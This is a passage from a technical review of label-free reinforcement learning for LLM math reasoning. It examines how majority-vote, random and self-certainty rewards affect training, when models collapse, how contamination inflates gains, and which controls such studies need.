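The measurement doesn't require a long run, because small mini-batches make models collapse sooner and kept them in roughly the same order. With a mini-batch of one problem, the seven models collapsed at steps 14, 19, 22, 112, 128, 172 and 195. He et al. estimate that these runs needed 1.19 billion tokens in total, 5.6 times fewer than the 6.66 billion for training all seven models with the answer key. Their estimate assumes 32 problems per step. With 64, their default elsewhere, the runs would need only 2.8 times fewer tokens.

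They also state that the method needs no true answers. But reward accuracy compares the majority vote with the answer key, so detecting a fall below 1% requires the key. A high majority-vote reward can't reliably signal a collapse, because it also approaches 1 in healthy runs on small training sets. A modest number of labelled problems would probably be enough to detect a collapse.

### How strong is the evidence for the collapse step?

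Seven models are too few to estimate the correlation precisely. Even if the sample correlation were 0.9, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.46 to 0.99.

The collapse steps also form two clusters, with three models at or before step 22 and four at or after step 112. If the four late models all improved more than the three early ones, but the order within each cluster was random, the rank correlation would still average 0.75. The test may therefore show only that there are two kinds of model. Differences of a few steps, such as 19 versus 22, are unlikely to mean much.

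Model family could explain such a split. In other experiments by He and colleagues, every Llama model collapsed (the base model by step 40), while some Qwen models remained stable throughout. If Qwen models also improve more with an answer key, we could predict much of the result from the family alone, without any training. A better test would compare many models within one family.

The available evidence from the Qwen family does not support using the collapse step to predict benchmark performance. He and colleagues found that Qwen3-1.7B-Base stayed stable much longer than Qwen3-4B-Base. Judging by the collapse step, the smaller model should therefore do better. But in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, training on the true answers raised the smaller model's average by 11.8 points and the larger one's by 26.4. The two studies used different response limits and numbers of passes, and some of the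 larger model's gain may have come from an unusually poor start. Its untrained MATH-500 score was 31.2%, nine points below the smaller model's, but it still finished far ahead.

The collapse step may partly measure how quickly a model changes during training. Rahman and colleagues found a similar link between speed and improvement when the rewards were correct. In their experiment with eight mathematics problems, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct nearly reached its maximum reward in 55 steps and gained 10.8 points on MATH-500, while Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B took 302 steps and gained 29.7 points. This supports the idea that fast learning on the training problems can predict smaller benchmark gains, but it again compares Llama with Qwen.

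Initial label accuracy on DAPO-17k is a simpler measure that might predict later improvement as well as the collapse step does, since it is probably related to both. Measuring it on 1,000 problems with eight rollouts each would take about 0.39 billion tokens for seven models, a third of the estimate for the collapse step, and would require no training. He and colleagues compared the collapse step only with the pass@k difference, so it remains unclear whether it adds any predictive information beyond initial label accuracy.

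Finally, the collapse step was tested as a predictor of gains from supervised training rather than label-free training. The two gains may be related, since the four models in the table from *When Self-Belief Misleads* rank in the same order by either one. Qwen3-4B-Base gained 17.3 points from votes and 26.4 from true answers, Qwen3-8B-Base 11.1 and 19.2, Phi-4-mini-instruct 10.7 and 14.5, and Qwen3-1.7B-Base 8.3 and 11.8. But both of a model's gains are measured from the same initial score, so a model that starts unusually low will appear to gain a lot from both. These results are therefore weak support for using the collapse step to choose models for label-free training.

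## Why can training on wrong rewards still help?

He and colleagues ran two experiments in which almost every reward was wrong, yet the model improved on problems outside the training set.

The first experiment trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on six MATH-500 problems, one at a time, with mean log-probability as the reward and eight rollouts per update. The problems were chosen because the model's most confident rollout on them was usually wrong. During this training, the model's greedy answers to two other MATH-500 problems changed from wrong to right.

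The model's answers to those two problems were easy to change from wrong to right. It had also learned to solve them when it trained on each alone, and its most confident rollout was usually right. He et al. conclude that sharpening spreads from one problem to others and helps wherever the model's confidence already favors the right answer. But training must have changed something besides confidence. If it had only made the model more confident in the most likely token at each step, the greedy answer would have stayed the same. The experiment also can't show that the confidence reward caused the improvement, because it had only two test problems and no comparison run with random rewards.

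For the second experiment, He and colleagues sampled 64 responses to each problem in DAPO-17k and selected 32 problems whose majority answer was wrong and had more than 40% of the votes. They then trained the same model on these problems for 600 steps, rewarding answers that matched the majority vote among eight rollouts. The majority was right on one or two of the 32 problems at a few early steps, and on none after step 100. Scores on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 still rose. He and colleagues attribute the stability of small training sets to overfitting, which could explain why the wrong answers did little harm, but not why scores rose.

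Ordinary test-time training raises the same question. After TTRL, Qwen2.5-Math-7B had an average accuracy of 68.1%, compared with 50.8% for a vote among 1,024 rollouts from the untrained model. A vote that large has very little sampling error, so the model must have learned to solve some problems on which its most probable answer was wrong. (He and colleagues give the benchmark as AIME 2024, but the score is much closer to TTRL's earlier result on AMC, 67.5%, than to its 43.3% on AIME.)

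### Why a prompt's own label matters little

Wilson and colleagues argue that such results are puzzling only if we treat each prompt separately, as the sharpening theorem does. GRPO adds up the contributions of all the prompts in a batch and applies the sum to one shared set of parameters:

$$G(r) = \sum_{i=1}^{B} g_i(r), \qquad g_i(r) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} A_{ij} \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{ij} \mid x_i)$$

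Here $B$ is the number of prompts in the batch, $n$ is the number of rollouts per prompt, and $A_{ij}$ is the advantage of rollout $j$ for prompt $i$. The vector $g_i$ is prompt $i$'s contribution to the parameter update.

When Wilson and colleagues took a small training step on one prompt with Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the model's output changed only 1.7 to 1.9 times as much on that prompt as on another one. If each prompt had its own parameters, the output on the other prompt would not have changed. Because He and colleagues used the same model, it is less surprising that training on one problem could change its answers to two others.

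In a large batch, a prompt's output changes mostly because of training on the other prompts. Training on the prompt itself accounted for 9.8% of the change with 8 prompts per batch, 0.38% with 64 and 0.13% with 128. These percentages understate its effect because the measure of change grows with the square of the step size (a step one-tenth the size changed the output about a hundredth as much). On a linear scale, 0.38% corresponds to about 6%, still a small part of the total.

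Wilson and colleagues then looked at 76 prompts with a wrong majority answer in the first training batch of Qwen3-4B-Base. They estimated that the update from the whole batch, with rewards based on majority votes, made correct answers more likely on 82% of these prompts. Nearly all of this improvement came from the other prompts in the batch, which helped about as much with majority-vote rewards as with rewards based on the answer key.

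### Shrinkage and misdirection

A wrong label can still do harm if many wrong labels push the same way. To measure this, Wilson and colleagues split the majority-vote update into a part along the answer-key update and a part at right angles to it:

$$G_{\text{vote}} = (1 - \beta) \, G_{\text{key}} + E_\perp$$

The number $\beta$ is the shrinkage, the fraction of the answer-key update that the vote fails to deliver. The vector $E_\perp$ is the misdirection, and its relative size is $R_\perp = \lVert E_\perp \rVert / \lVert G_{\text{key}} \rVert$. The cosine of the angle between the two updates is

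$$\cos(G_{\text{vote}}, G_{\text{key}}) = \frac{1 - \beta}{\sqrt{(1 - \beta)^2 + R_\perp^2}}$$

Shrinkage acts like a lower learning rate, so only misdirection changes what the model learns.

Whether misdirection survives in a large batch depends on how vectors add. For $B$ vectors of typical length $s$ whose average pairwise alignment is $\rho$,

$$\left\lVert \sum_{i=1}^{B} v_i \right\rVert^2 = B s^2 \, \big(1 + (B - 1)\rho\big)$$

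If 256 vectors of length 1 have no common direction ($\rho = 0$), their sum has length 16. An alignment of $\rho = 0.022$ raises the length to 41, and perfect alignment ($\rho = 1$) raises it to 256. A weak common direction can therefore dominate the sum of many vectors.

Applying this formula to the errors and to the answer-key pushes gives

$$R_\perp^2 = \varepsilon \, \frac{s_e^2}{s_g^2} \cdot \frac{1 + (\varepsilon B - 1)\rho_e}{1 + (B - 1)\rho_g}$$

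where $\varepsilon$ is the share of prompts with a wrong majority, $s_e$ and $s_g$ are the typical lengths of the errors and the answer-key pushes, and $\rho_e$ and $\rho_g$ are their average alignments. Error coherence is $\rho_e$. The table shows $R_\perp$ when half the majorities are wrong, errors and pushes have the same typical length, and $\rho_g = 0.02$.

| Prompts per batch | Incoherent errors ($\rho_e = 0$) | Coherent errors ($\rho_e = 0.02$) |
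|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| 256 | 0.29 | 0.54 |
| 4,096 | 0.08 | 0.50 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.50 |

Incoherent errors cancel once the batch is much larger than $1/\rho_g$, whatever the error rate. Wilson and colleagues estimate this critical batch size at 43 prompts for Qwen3-1.7B-Base, 37 for Qwen3-4B-Base and 66 for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. A higher error rate still causes more misdirection in any finite batch. This matters on hard problems, where *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* reports that wrong majorities are much more common.

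The formula is only bookkeeping. It says what follows if errors are incoherent, and whether they are is a question for measurement.

### Why random flips only shorten the step

Random mistakes are the simplest kind of incoherent error. If a program flips each 0/1 reward independently with probability $e$, the false positive and false negative rates both equal $e$, so the factor $J$ from Gupta and Joshi's review is $1 - 2e$. Correct rollouts then get $1 - 2e$ more reward on average than wrong ones, instead of 1 more, and the expected advantages and update shrink in the same proportion. Flipping 20% of the rewards shrinks the expected update to 60% of its original size without changing its direction.

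Gupta and Joshi note that this factor is exact only if the algorithm subtracts the mean without dividing by the standard deviation. GRPO does both, but Wilson and colleagues included the division when they recalculated their comparison of the vote and the answer key, and found almost no difference in direction.

The flips also add noise, which a real run has to average out. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, flipping 10% of individual rewards lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.7 points, while flipping all the rewards in up to 15% of groups lowered them by less than 2. Unanimous groups may explain the difference. If all eight rollouts are correct, flipping all eight rewards still produces no update, but flipping one gives a correct rollout an advantage of −2.65.

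A wrong majority-vote label is always an answer the model itself produced, not a random flip, so training can reinforce it. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) calls a label "inactive" when the model can't produce it and training therefore can't reinforce it, so a wrong majority is never inactive. Such errors can cancel only if they differ between prompts.

### Comparing the directions of updates

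To test this, Wilson and colleagues computed the gradient of each response's log-probability and compressed it to 65,536 numbers, nearly preserving the angles between gradients. They could recombine these gradients under any reward without sampling new responses.

Even two perfect updates would not match, because most of each push is specific to its prompt. Wilson and colleagues therefore split the prompts into two halves and measured three cosines: $X$ between the vote's update on one half and the key's on the other, $Y$ between the key's updates on the two halves, and $Z$ between the vote's updates on the two halves. The ratio

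$$c_\infty = \frac{X}{\sqrt{YZ}}$$

estimates the cosine that an unlimited number of prompts would give. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, $X$ was 0.834, $Y$ 0.842 and $Z$ 0.831, so the corrected cosine is close to 1. Sampling error can push the estimate above 1, although no true cosine can exceed it.

| Model | Prompts | Key against key | Vote against key | Corrected cosine (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
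| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 636 | 0.842 | 0.834 | 0.998 (0.988 to 1.006) |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 164 | 0.606 | 0.600 | 0.999 (0.965 to 1.043) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 151 | 0.799 | 0.818 | 1.010 (0.968 to 1.021) |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 247 | 0.371 | 0.360 | 0.997 (0.921 to 1.072) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 208 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 1.013 (0.940 to 1.073) |

The evidence is strongest for Qwen3-1.7B-Base, whose interval rules out angles above about 9 degrees. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, an angle of 23 degrees is still possible.

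The errors also looked incoherent. For Qwen3-4B-Base, their average pairwise cosine was 0.0004 on prompts with a correct majority and 0.0002 on prompts with a wrong one, about the same as for a random reward. The averages for the answer-key pushes were higher, at 0.022 and 0.0066.

In a real batch, the cancellation is incomplete. The angle between the updates from the vote and the answer key was 22 degrees at the start of training, 36 degrees at step 10, and 14 degrees at step 20. At step 10, even two halves of the answer-key update agreed poorly with each other. A second run showed the same dip in agreement, which Wilson and colleagues can't explain.

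### Error structure against error rate

The clearest experiment holds the error rate fixed and changes which rewards are wrong. Wilson and colleagues flipped about 20% of the answer-key rewards on Qwen3-1.7B-Base's responses, either at random or by length. Flipping by length took the reward away from the longest correct responses and gave it to the shortest wrong ones, so every error favoured shorter responses.

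| Reward | Share of wrong rewards | Corrected cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Random flips | 20.4% | 1.01 |
| Flips by length | 9.7% | 0.77 |
| Flips by length | 20.4% | 0.29 |
| Flips by length | 31.4% | −0.13 |
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| Vote weighted by self-certainty | 23.3% | 0.98 |
| Self-certainty | – | 0.90 |
| Self-certainty, adjusted for length | – | 0.97 |
| Response length | – | −0.42 |

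Flipping rewards at random left the update's direction intact, while flipping the same share according to response length turned it about 73 degrees away from the correct direction. When 31% of rewards were flipped by length, the update pointed slightly away from the correct one.

Self-certainty falls short because it favours confident responses on every prompt, and a larger batch does not remove a preference shared by all prompts. The size of the shortfall depends on the model. On Qwen2.5-7B, adjusting for length raised the cosine from only 0.54 to 0.96, so most of the misdirection came from length. This fits what Intuitor's developers found when the same model kept adding unrelated problems to its answers. On the two Llama models, the same adjustment lowered the cosine, from 0.855 to 0.786 on the 3B model and from 0.883 to 0.756 on the 8B model.

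The damage depends on the size of the errors as well as their coherence, as the formula for $R_\perp$ implies. A learned reward model had the most coherent errors of all the rewards tested (0.054) but a cosine of 0.98, while response length had less coherent errors (0.014) and a cosine of −0.42.

These comparisons concern single updates, but full training runs with deliberately faulty checkers support the same distinction. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B to add and subtract decimals. Moderate random errors in the checker delayed learning but hardly changed the final accuracy. In another test, the checker accepted some wrong answers near the true one. Training could collapse when these errors were lopsided around the true answer, but accuracy only levelled off when they were symmetric, even though the symmetric checker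 made strictly more errors.

### What wrong votes have in common with right ones

Wrong labels do little harm because their errors cancel out. But for a model to improve when nearly all the majority answers are wrong, the votes must also contain useful information.

There is some evidence that wrong majority votes push the model in a common direction. On prompts where Qwen3-4B-Base's majority answer was wrong, the vote's pushes had an average pairwise cosine of 0.0093, higher than the 0.0066 for the answer key's pushes. This direction must be largely the one that the key's pushes share, because the differences between the vote's and the key's pushes had no common direction.

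The main analysis excludes prompts where all 16 rollouts get the same reward from the answer key, because the key then produces no update to compare against. This removed 92 of the 256 prompts in the first batch, and the published counts suggest that every rollout was wrong on all 92. The vote can still produce an update on these prompts by rewarding one wrong answer over the others.

When Wilson and colleagues put these prompts back, the corrected cosine barely changed (0.985), but the vote's update grew from 1.14 to 1.62 times the length of the answer key's, and misdirection rose from 0.43 to 0.75. They interpret the growth as extra length with nothing in the key's update to align with. But by their formula, the part along the key's update must also have grown, from about 1.06 to 1.44, so voting on problems the model never solved pushed it further in the direction the key would have.

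It isn't clear what the model learns from this shared push. It may learn to finish with an answer a program can read. A third of Qwen3-4B-Base's initial responses had no readable answer, and both the vote and the key give such responses a reward of 0. So even a vote for a wrong answer favours responses with a readable answer over those without one. In the answer-key run, the share of responses with a readable answer rose from 67% to 84% in eight steps.

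Readable answers can't easily explain all of the improvement, because a majority vote doesn't count unreadable responses. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with the majority-vote reward and tested it on the 134 hardest MATH-500 problems, almost none of which were in the training data. Before training, the majority answer among 64 responses was wrong on 66 of the problems. By step 20, it was right on 13 of those 66, and only 3 of the other 68 had changed from right to wrong.

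Some majorities would change through resampling alone. To estimate how many, Wilson and colleagues compared two halves of the trained model's responses and found that 4 of 55 majorities that were wrong in one half were right in the other. The difference between 13 in 66 and 4 in 55 is only borderline significant, but majority accuracy on the whole set also rose by 8 points (95% interval 3 to 14). Wang and colleagues trained a small Qwen mathematics model on AMC and also found that it occasionally solved problems on which its first vote had been wrong. They too suggest that related problems share reasoning.

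### Where answer-key training pulls ahead

Wilson and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen3-4B-Base with the vote and another with the answer key, giving both the same 256 prompts at each step. The runs ended further apart than we would expect if the two updates had pointed in exactly the same direction throughout training. The table shows accuracy on MATH-500 after 20 steps.

| Measure | Gain from the vote | Gain from the answer key |
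|---|---|---|
| maj@1 (one response) | 23.7 points | 26.2 points |
| maj@64 | 2.6 points | 9.9 points |

Training on the majority vote produced about nine-tenths of the single-response gain from training on the answer key, but only a quarter of the gain in maj@64. Maj@64 rose from 0.747 to 0.772 with the vote and to 0.845 with the key. With the vote, the model mostly learned to give its majority answer more reliably.

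Doubling the vote's batch to 512 prompts did not close the gap at step 10, so too little averaging within each batch is probably not the cause. The errors may instead build up over time. Between steps 3 and 11, the average cosine between the vote's errors at different steps was 0.030, compared with 0.001 for a random reward and 0.400 for the answer-key updates. The sum of the vote's errors grew slightly faster than it would have if they had pointed in random directions ($p = 0.005$).

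The formula for sums implies that, with a cosine of 0.03, the shared part of the errors would dominate after about 33 steps. The errors would still be small compared with the answer-key updates, which agree with one another far more. If these figures held, the build-up could slow learning but would not make a model collapse unless the errors came to agree with one another much more later in training.

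The runs are too short to show whether they do. They lasted 26 steps and covered less than a quarter of the 29,000 training problems, so no problem came up twice. After step 15, the entropy of the vote-trained model rose sharply, and Wilson and colleagues do not analyse that stage. They also trained only one model. The other four models provide evidence only about updates at the start of training.

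Another result also shows that label accuracy is a poor guide to how much of the answer-key update the labels deliver. At step 20, Wilson and colleagues replaced the model's current votes with majority answers from the untrained model. These older labels were right on 33% of prompts, almost as many as the current ones (35%), but they delivered only 63% of the answer-key update, compared with 98% for the current labels. The model's answers had changed during training, so the old labels no longer matched them.

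### Repeated prompts

Wilson and colleagues expect errors not to cancel out when training returns to the same prompts, because the same errors then repeat and add up. The experiment with 32 wrong majorities seems to contradict this, since the model saw each problem 600 times and its benchmark scores still rose.

The warning was correct for the training problems. The rollouts converged on wrong answers, and no vote was right after step 100. Each problem has only a small effect on the model in a batch of 32, but that effect is in the same direction every time, so it can eventually determine the answer. The prompt-level account works best here because it predicts what happens to a problem the model sees repeatedly, while the batch-level account describes a first pass through many different problems.

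The errors spread less than one might expect, given that the batch of 32 prompts was smaller than the critical size of 43 and repeating the same prompts adds no new ones to average over. The errors probably stopped growing once the votes no longer disagreed, as in other runs on small training sets. The useful part of the votes could have spread to other problems before then.

Wang and colleagues applied TTRL to Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on the 30 problems of AIME 2025, where its accuracy before training was 0.8%, and the run collapsed before its final checkpoint. This is not a clear counterexample, because they measured accuracy on the training problems, where He and colleagues' model also ended with no correct votes. Neither study compares training problems with other problems closely enough to show how far such errors spread.

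### How errors become coherent

The shared parameters that let good habits spread can also spread a bad one. *Don't Peek at the Answer* gives a simple model of how this happens. It assigns each possible final answer $k$ a score

$$\ell_k(x) = w_k \cdot h(x) + b_k$$

where $h(x)$ is the model's internal state just before it answers prompt $x$. The weights $w_k$ and the bias $b_k$ are the same for every prompt. GRPO changes $b_k$ in proportion to the total advantage of the rollouts that answered $k$, so each vote that an answer wins raises its bias. If 1 wins more votes than any other answer, it becomes more likely on every prompt and wins still more votes.

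An answer key would penalise the answer 1 whenever it is wrong and another rollout is right, but majority voting penalises it only when it loses the vote. Once every rollout answers 1, the model stops learning and keeps giving that answer.

This argument treats a whole answer as a single choice and holds the other scores fixed, so it shows how a collapse can happen but doesn't prove that one must. It fits the paper's experiments, in which the number of different answers in each batch fell rapidly as accuracy collapsed. In Wilson and colleagues' terms, wrong votes that once went to a different answer on each prompt now all go to the same one, and larger batches no longer help. Their measurements end at step 20, so nobody has yet tracked error coherence through a collapse.

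## How much of the gain comes from the base model?

Wrong votes can still help because their errors partly cancel, so training still favours correct answers overall. With coin-flip rewards, training should favour neither correct nor wrong responses, because the factor $J$ from Gupta and Joshi's review is zero. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) nevertheless found that coin-flip rewards made one model much better at mathematics. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which started at 49.4% on MATH-500, for 300 steps with GRPO and five different rewards.

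| A response earns 1 if | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| Its answer matches the answer key | 29.1 |
| Its answer matches the untrained model's majority answer | 27.1 |
| Its answer matches a majority answer that is wrong | 24.1 |
| A coin lands heads | 21.4 |
| It puts any answer in a box | 13.8 |

The majority answers came from 64 responses by the untrained model and stayed fixed during training, unlike TTRL's. The wrong-label run used only problems where the majority answer was wrong.

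The model trained on majority votes scored 27.1 points higher than the untrained model but only 5.7 points higher than the one trained on coin flips. Only those 5.7 points are evidence that the model learned from the majority-vote labels.

On AIME 2024, rewards based on the answer key raised the score by 15.3 points, and the three spurious rewards (for wrong labels, coin flips and boxed answers) raised it by about 10 points each. On AIME 2025, which took place after the model's training data ended, the answer key had a clear advantage. The other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

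### Other model families

Shao and colleagues repeated the experiment on eight more models. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved with every reward except coin flips. Two OLMo-2 models improved substantially only with the answer key. The spurious rewards almost never helped the Llama models and sometimes made them worse.

They also ran TTRL on ten models for 100 steps. It worked well on the Qwen models but, with few exceptions, not on the others. However, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained 14 points on MATH-500 in the original TTRL tests, and Bai and colleagues also found gains on Llama models. The difference between model families therefore depends partly on the training setup.

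The answer also depends on the task. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that spurious rewards helped a Llama model on two kinds of task, Operation and Counterfactual, but on none of the others in its comparison.

### Clipping and existing habits

Shao and colleagues explain the coin-flip result by the model's existing habit of writing Python and a mechanism that could strengthen it. Before this training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B included code in 65% of its MATH-500 responses, although it could not run the code and had to predict the output. Responses with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. (One of the paper's tables gives 35.0% for the rest, which does not fit the overall score of 49.4%.) Training with any of the spurious rewards raised the share of responses with code to about 90% or more.

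Several tests support the link between Python use and the gain. Making the untrained model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score to 64.4%, while the same opening lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2%. The format reward no longer produced a gain when it also required responses to contain no Python. However, rewarding answers that matched wrong labels still produced the full gain on MATH-500 under the same requirement, so training must have strengthened other habits as well. Shao and colleagues suggest that one of these was repeating less.

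Coin-flip rewards give each response an average advantage of zero, so something else must favour the habit, and the proposed mechanism is GRPO's clipping. When a trainer makes several updates from one batch, clipping removes the reward for a token whose probability has risen by more than 20%, and the penalty for one whose probability has fallen by more than 20%. The first token can still be penalised and the second can still be rewarded, so random rewards pull both back towards their old probabilities. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang et al., 2025) gives the example of a token with probability 0.85. Its upper limit would be 1.02, which no probability can reach, so clipping corrects only its falls. Tokens that are already likely therefore tend to become more likely.

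The experiments disagree about whether clipping matters. Shao and colleagues disabled clipping in three ways and found no reliable gain over 650 steps, although runs with some random seeds improved. The first version of their paper left the exact mechanism open, but the abstract of the February 2026 revision presents clipping as the explanation. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) used the same model and settings and found that accuracy often rose without clipping and could fall with it. Some unclipped runs improved in both studies, so clipping cannot be necessary for a gain.

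Chen and colleagues also calculate that the unclipped part of the update is about 17 times as large as the correction from clipping, which affected at most 0.2% of tokens. This is weaker evidence than the runs because the larger part is random and averages to zero, so a small but steady bias from clipping could still outweigh it over many steps.

Their entropy measurements are more relevant to intrinsic rewards. Random rewards made the model more confident with clipping and less confident without it, and accuracy could improve in either case. So even when accuracy and confidence rise together, the rise in confidence may not have caused the gain.

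### Memorised problems

Another possibility is that the model had already seen the test. Wu and colleagues gave models the first 60% of each benchmark problem. The table shows the percentage of problems for which the models reproduced the remaining text exactly.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 33.7 | 0 |
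| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also correctly answered 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems, compared with 2.4% for Llama. Much of the evidence for intrinsic rewards comes from the three benchmarks whose problems Qwen could complete.

If the model remembered so much, the prompt seems to explain much of why it initially scored only 49.4%. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's official chat template lowers the accuracy of its base models, and that reinforcement learning mostly restores the accuracy Qwen2.5-Math-7B already had without the template. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a blog post by Shao's team, reports that before any reinforcement learning, an irrelevant prompt raised the model's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over the default prompt. The resulting score of about 69% is two points below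 that of the model trained with random rewards.

To test spurious rewards without memorised problems, Wu and colleagues generated random arithmetic expressions and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 of them at a time. The answers were long decimals that the model rarely got exactly right, so the correct reward gave partial credit for close answers. With this reward, the model's average score eventually exceeded the untrained model's best score in 16 attempts. Random rewards and wrong majority labels led to small, unstable changes that faded as the expressions grew from five steps to ten. Rewarding wrong answers and penalising correct ones quickly ruined the model's performance.

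Wu and colleagues conclude that the gains on MATH-500 come from contamination rather than mathematical ability. Their experiment does not establish this, because it changes the task as well as removing the contamination. Spurious rewards might fail to help a model evaluate a long expression to many decimal places even if memory played no part in their success on contest problems. Shao and colleagues also found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in familiar problems, which it could not have done by recalling answers alone.

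In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for evidence of memorization inside the model. They first measured perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns a text higher probability. During training on incorrect rewards, Qwen's perplexity on MATH-500 answers fell while its perplexity on the full text rose. For Llama and OLMo, both perplexities rose.

They then copied internal activations from the trained model into the untrained one, layer by layer, to see which layers restored correct answers. Copying the feed-forward parts, which are thought to store much of a model's factual knowledge, worked well up to layer 20 and much less well from layer 21. It hardly worked at any layer in Llama. Yan and colleagues conclude that layers 18 to 20 trigger recall of a memorised solution. They also report that scaling particular neurons in this circuit can raise or lower performance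 on contaminated benchmarks.

However, they counted a problem as "leaked" if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. A problem that the model solved through better reasoning, or by putting its answer in a readable format, would also count as leaked. The experiment shows where training changed the model, but it is weaker evidence that the change is recall. On LiveMathBench, the uncontaminated control, the model improved slightly on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. Yan and colleagues attribute this improvement to format and existing abilities, not to memory.

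Both teams also found similar signs of memorisation in the newer Qwen3 series, which was used in many of the experiments on collapse and error coherence.

### Are stronger models more likely to benefit?

Chen and colleagues argue that random rewards help models that are already good at the task, whatever their family. Their main example is an 8-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Without clipping, random rewards raised its MATH-500 score from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, before its gradients exploded. It also improved with clipping. The weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not make similar gains, although it had probably seen the benchmark too. On harder training problems from past AIME contests, the distilled Llama and QwQ-32B, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, improved steadily at first, while Qwen2.5-Math-7B fluctuated without much progress.

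Their theory concerns the advantage that correct responses lose when a coin decides the rewards. If $n_c$ of $G$ responses are correct, the expected loss, before division by the standard deviation, is

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta] = \frac{n_c (G - n_c)}{G}$$

For a group of eight, this loss is 2 when four responses are correct and 0.875 when seven are. Chen and colleagues infer that stronger models suffer less damage. But the loss is also 0.875 when only one response is correct, and in every case it equals the whole advantage that an answer key would have given the correct responses. The formula helps explain why training fluctuates less when most responses are correct, but not why accuracy should rise.

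The distilled model is not a clean test of contamination either, because Chen and colleagues state that both its base model and its teacher show signs of having been trained on MATH-500. It does show that random rewards can affect Llama models.

### Random rewards as a probe

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) avoids the contamination problem by using a program to generate school-style arithmetic problems. It also holds the architecture fixed by comparing checkpoints of a single model, OLMo-2-7B, from different points in its original training. That training began with pretraining, mostly on web text, and continued with "mid-training" on a smaller set of selected, task-focused data. Each reinforcement learning run lasted 500 steps.

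| Checkpoint | Accuracy before | Average gain, answer key | Average gain, coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early pretraining (34 billion tokens) | – | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| End of pretraining (3,896 billion tokens) | 2.5% | 79.5 | 4.3 |
| 5 billion tokens into mid-training | 13.5% | – | 26.8 |

Mao and colleagues describe these as three stages. At first the model can't learn the task even from correct rewards, then it can learn only from correct rewards, and finally it can improve without them. Improvement in the last stage is erratic. Four of the eight coin-flip runs from the third checkpoint reached between 59.0% and 77.5%, accounting for most of that checkpoint's average gain. Across twelve mid-training checkpoints, the average change ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points at only three.

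The low starting scores may account for some of the average gain. A model at 13.5% can lose at most 13.5 points but can gain up to 86.5, so even random changes could raise the mean if they happen to help a lot in a few runs. Identifying those runs requires an answer key.

A second experiment tests the claim that the gains depend on how good the sampled responses are. Mao and colleagues trained the last two checkpoints in the table on the same responses with the same random rewards, 16 times each. With responses from the earlier checkpoint, the earlier model gained 0.6 points on average and the later one 4.5. With responses from the later checkpoint, the average gains were 2.9 and 13.7 points. The first comparison is weak evidence because one run, which rose from 13.5% to 80.0%, accounts for 4.2 of the 4.5 points. The second does not depend on a single run and suggests that the state of the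 model affects the gain, as well as the quality of the responses.

In a third experiment, they replaced the questions with random tokens. When the prompt kept its instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems. When the whole prompt was random, no run exceeded 23%. The runs that kept the instruction had no problems to solve, so their gains must have come from better use of abilities the model already had. Mao and colleagues concede that the model may simply have learned to produce its answers more reliably.

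### How little has to change

A reward without information is more likely to help if the useful change to the model is small. With ordinary RLVR, that change can be very small. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu et al., 2026) compared Qwen3-4B-Base with a copy trained by RLVR on 120 AIME problems. The base model wrote the responses, but the trained model supplied the token wherever the two models' first choices differed, which was at about 4% of positions. This recovered 90.5% of the gain in accuracy. Forcing the base model to start with "Alright" recovered 35% on its own.

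The borrowed tokens still came from a trained model, so the base model would not have identified where to change its response. The training also did more than sharpen the base model's distribution. Power sampling, which draws responses from a sharpened version of that distribution, did no better than greedy decoding under the same length limit.

Training with correct rewards also relies heavily on what the base model can already do. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found that RLVR made the model more likely to answer correctly within a few attempts but reduced the range of problems it could solve given many attempts. It is therefore not unusual that gains from intrinsic rewards come from the base model, but a study has to show how much of the base model's ability the reward itself brought out.

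### Controls for studies of intrinsic rewards

These results suggest five controls:

- **A random-reward run**, repeated with several seeds, shows how much the model improves when the reward has no information about correctness.
- **A format-only run** shows how much comes from learning to give a readable answer.
- **Clean or recent benchmarks** limit the role of memory. They can be problems written after the model's training data ended or problems generated by a program.
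- **Several model families** show whether the result depends on one developer's pretraining data.
- **A properly measured starting score** prevents a poor prompt from looking like a lack of ability.

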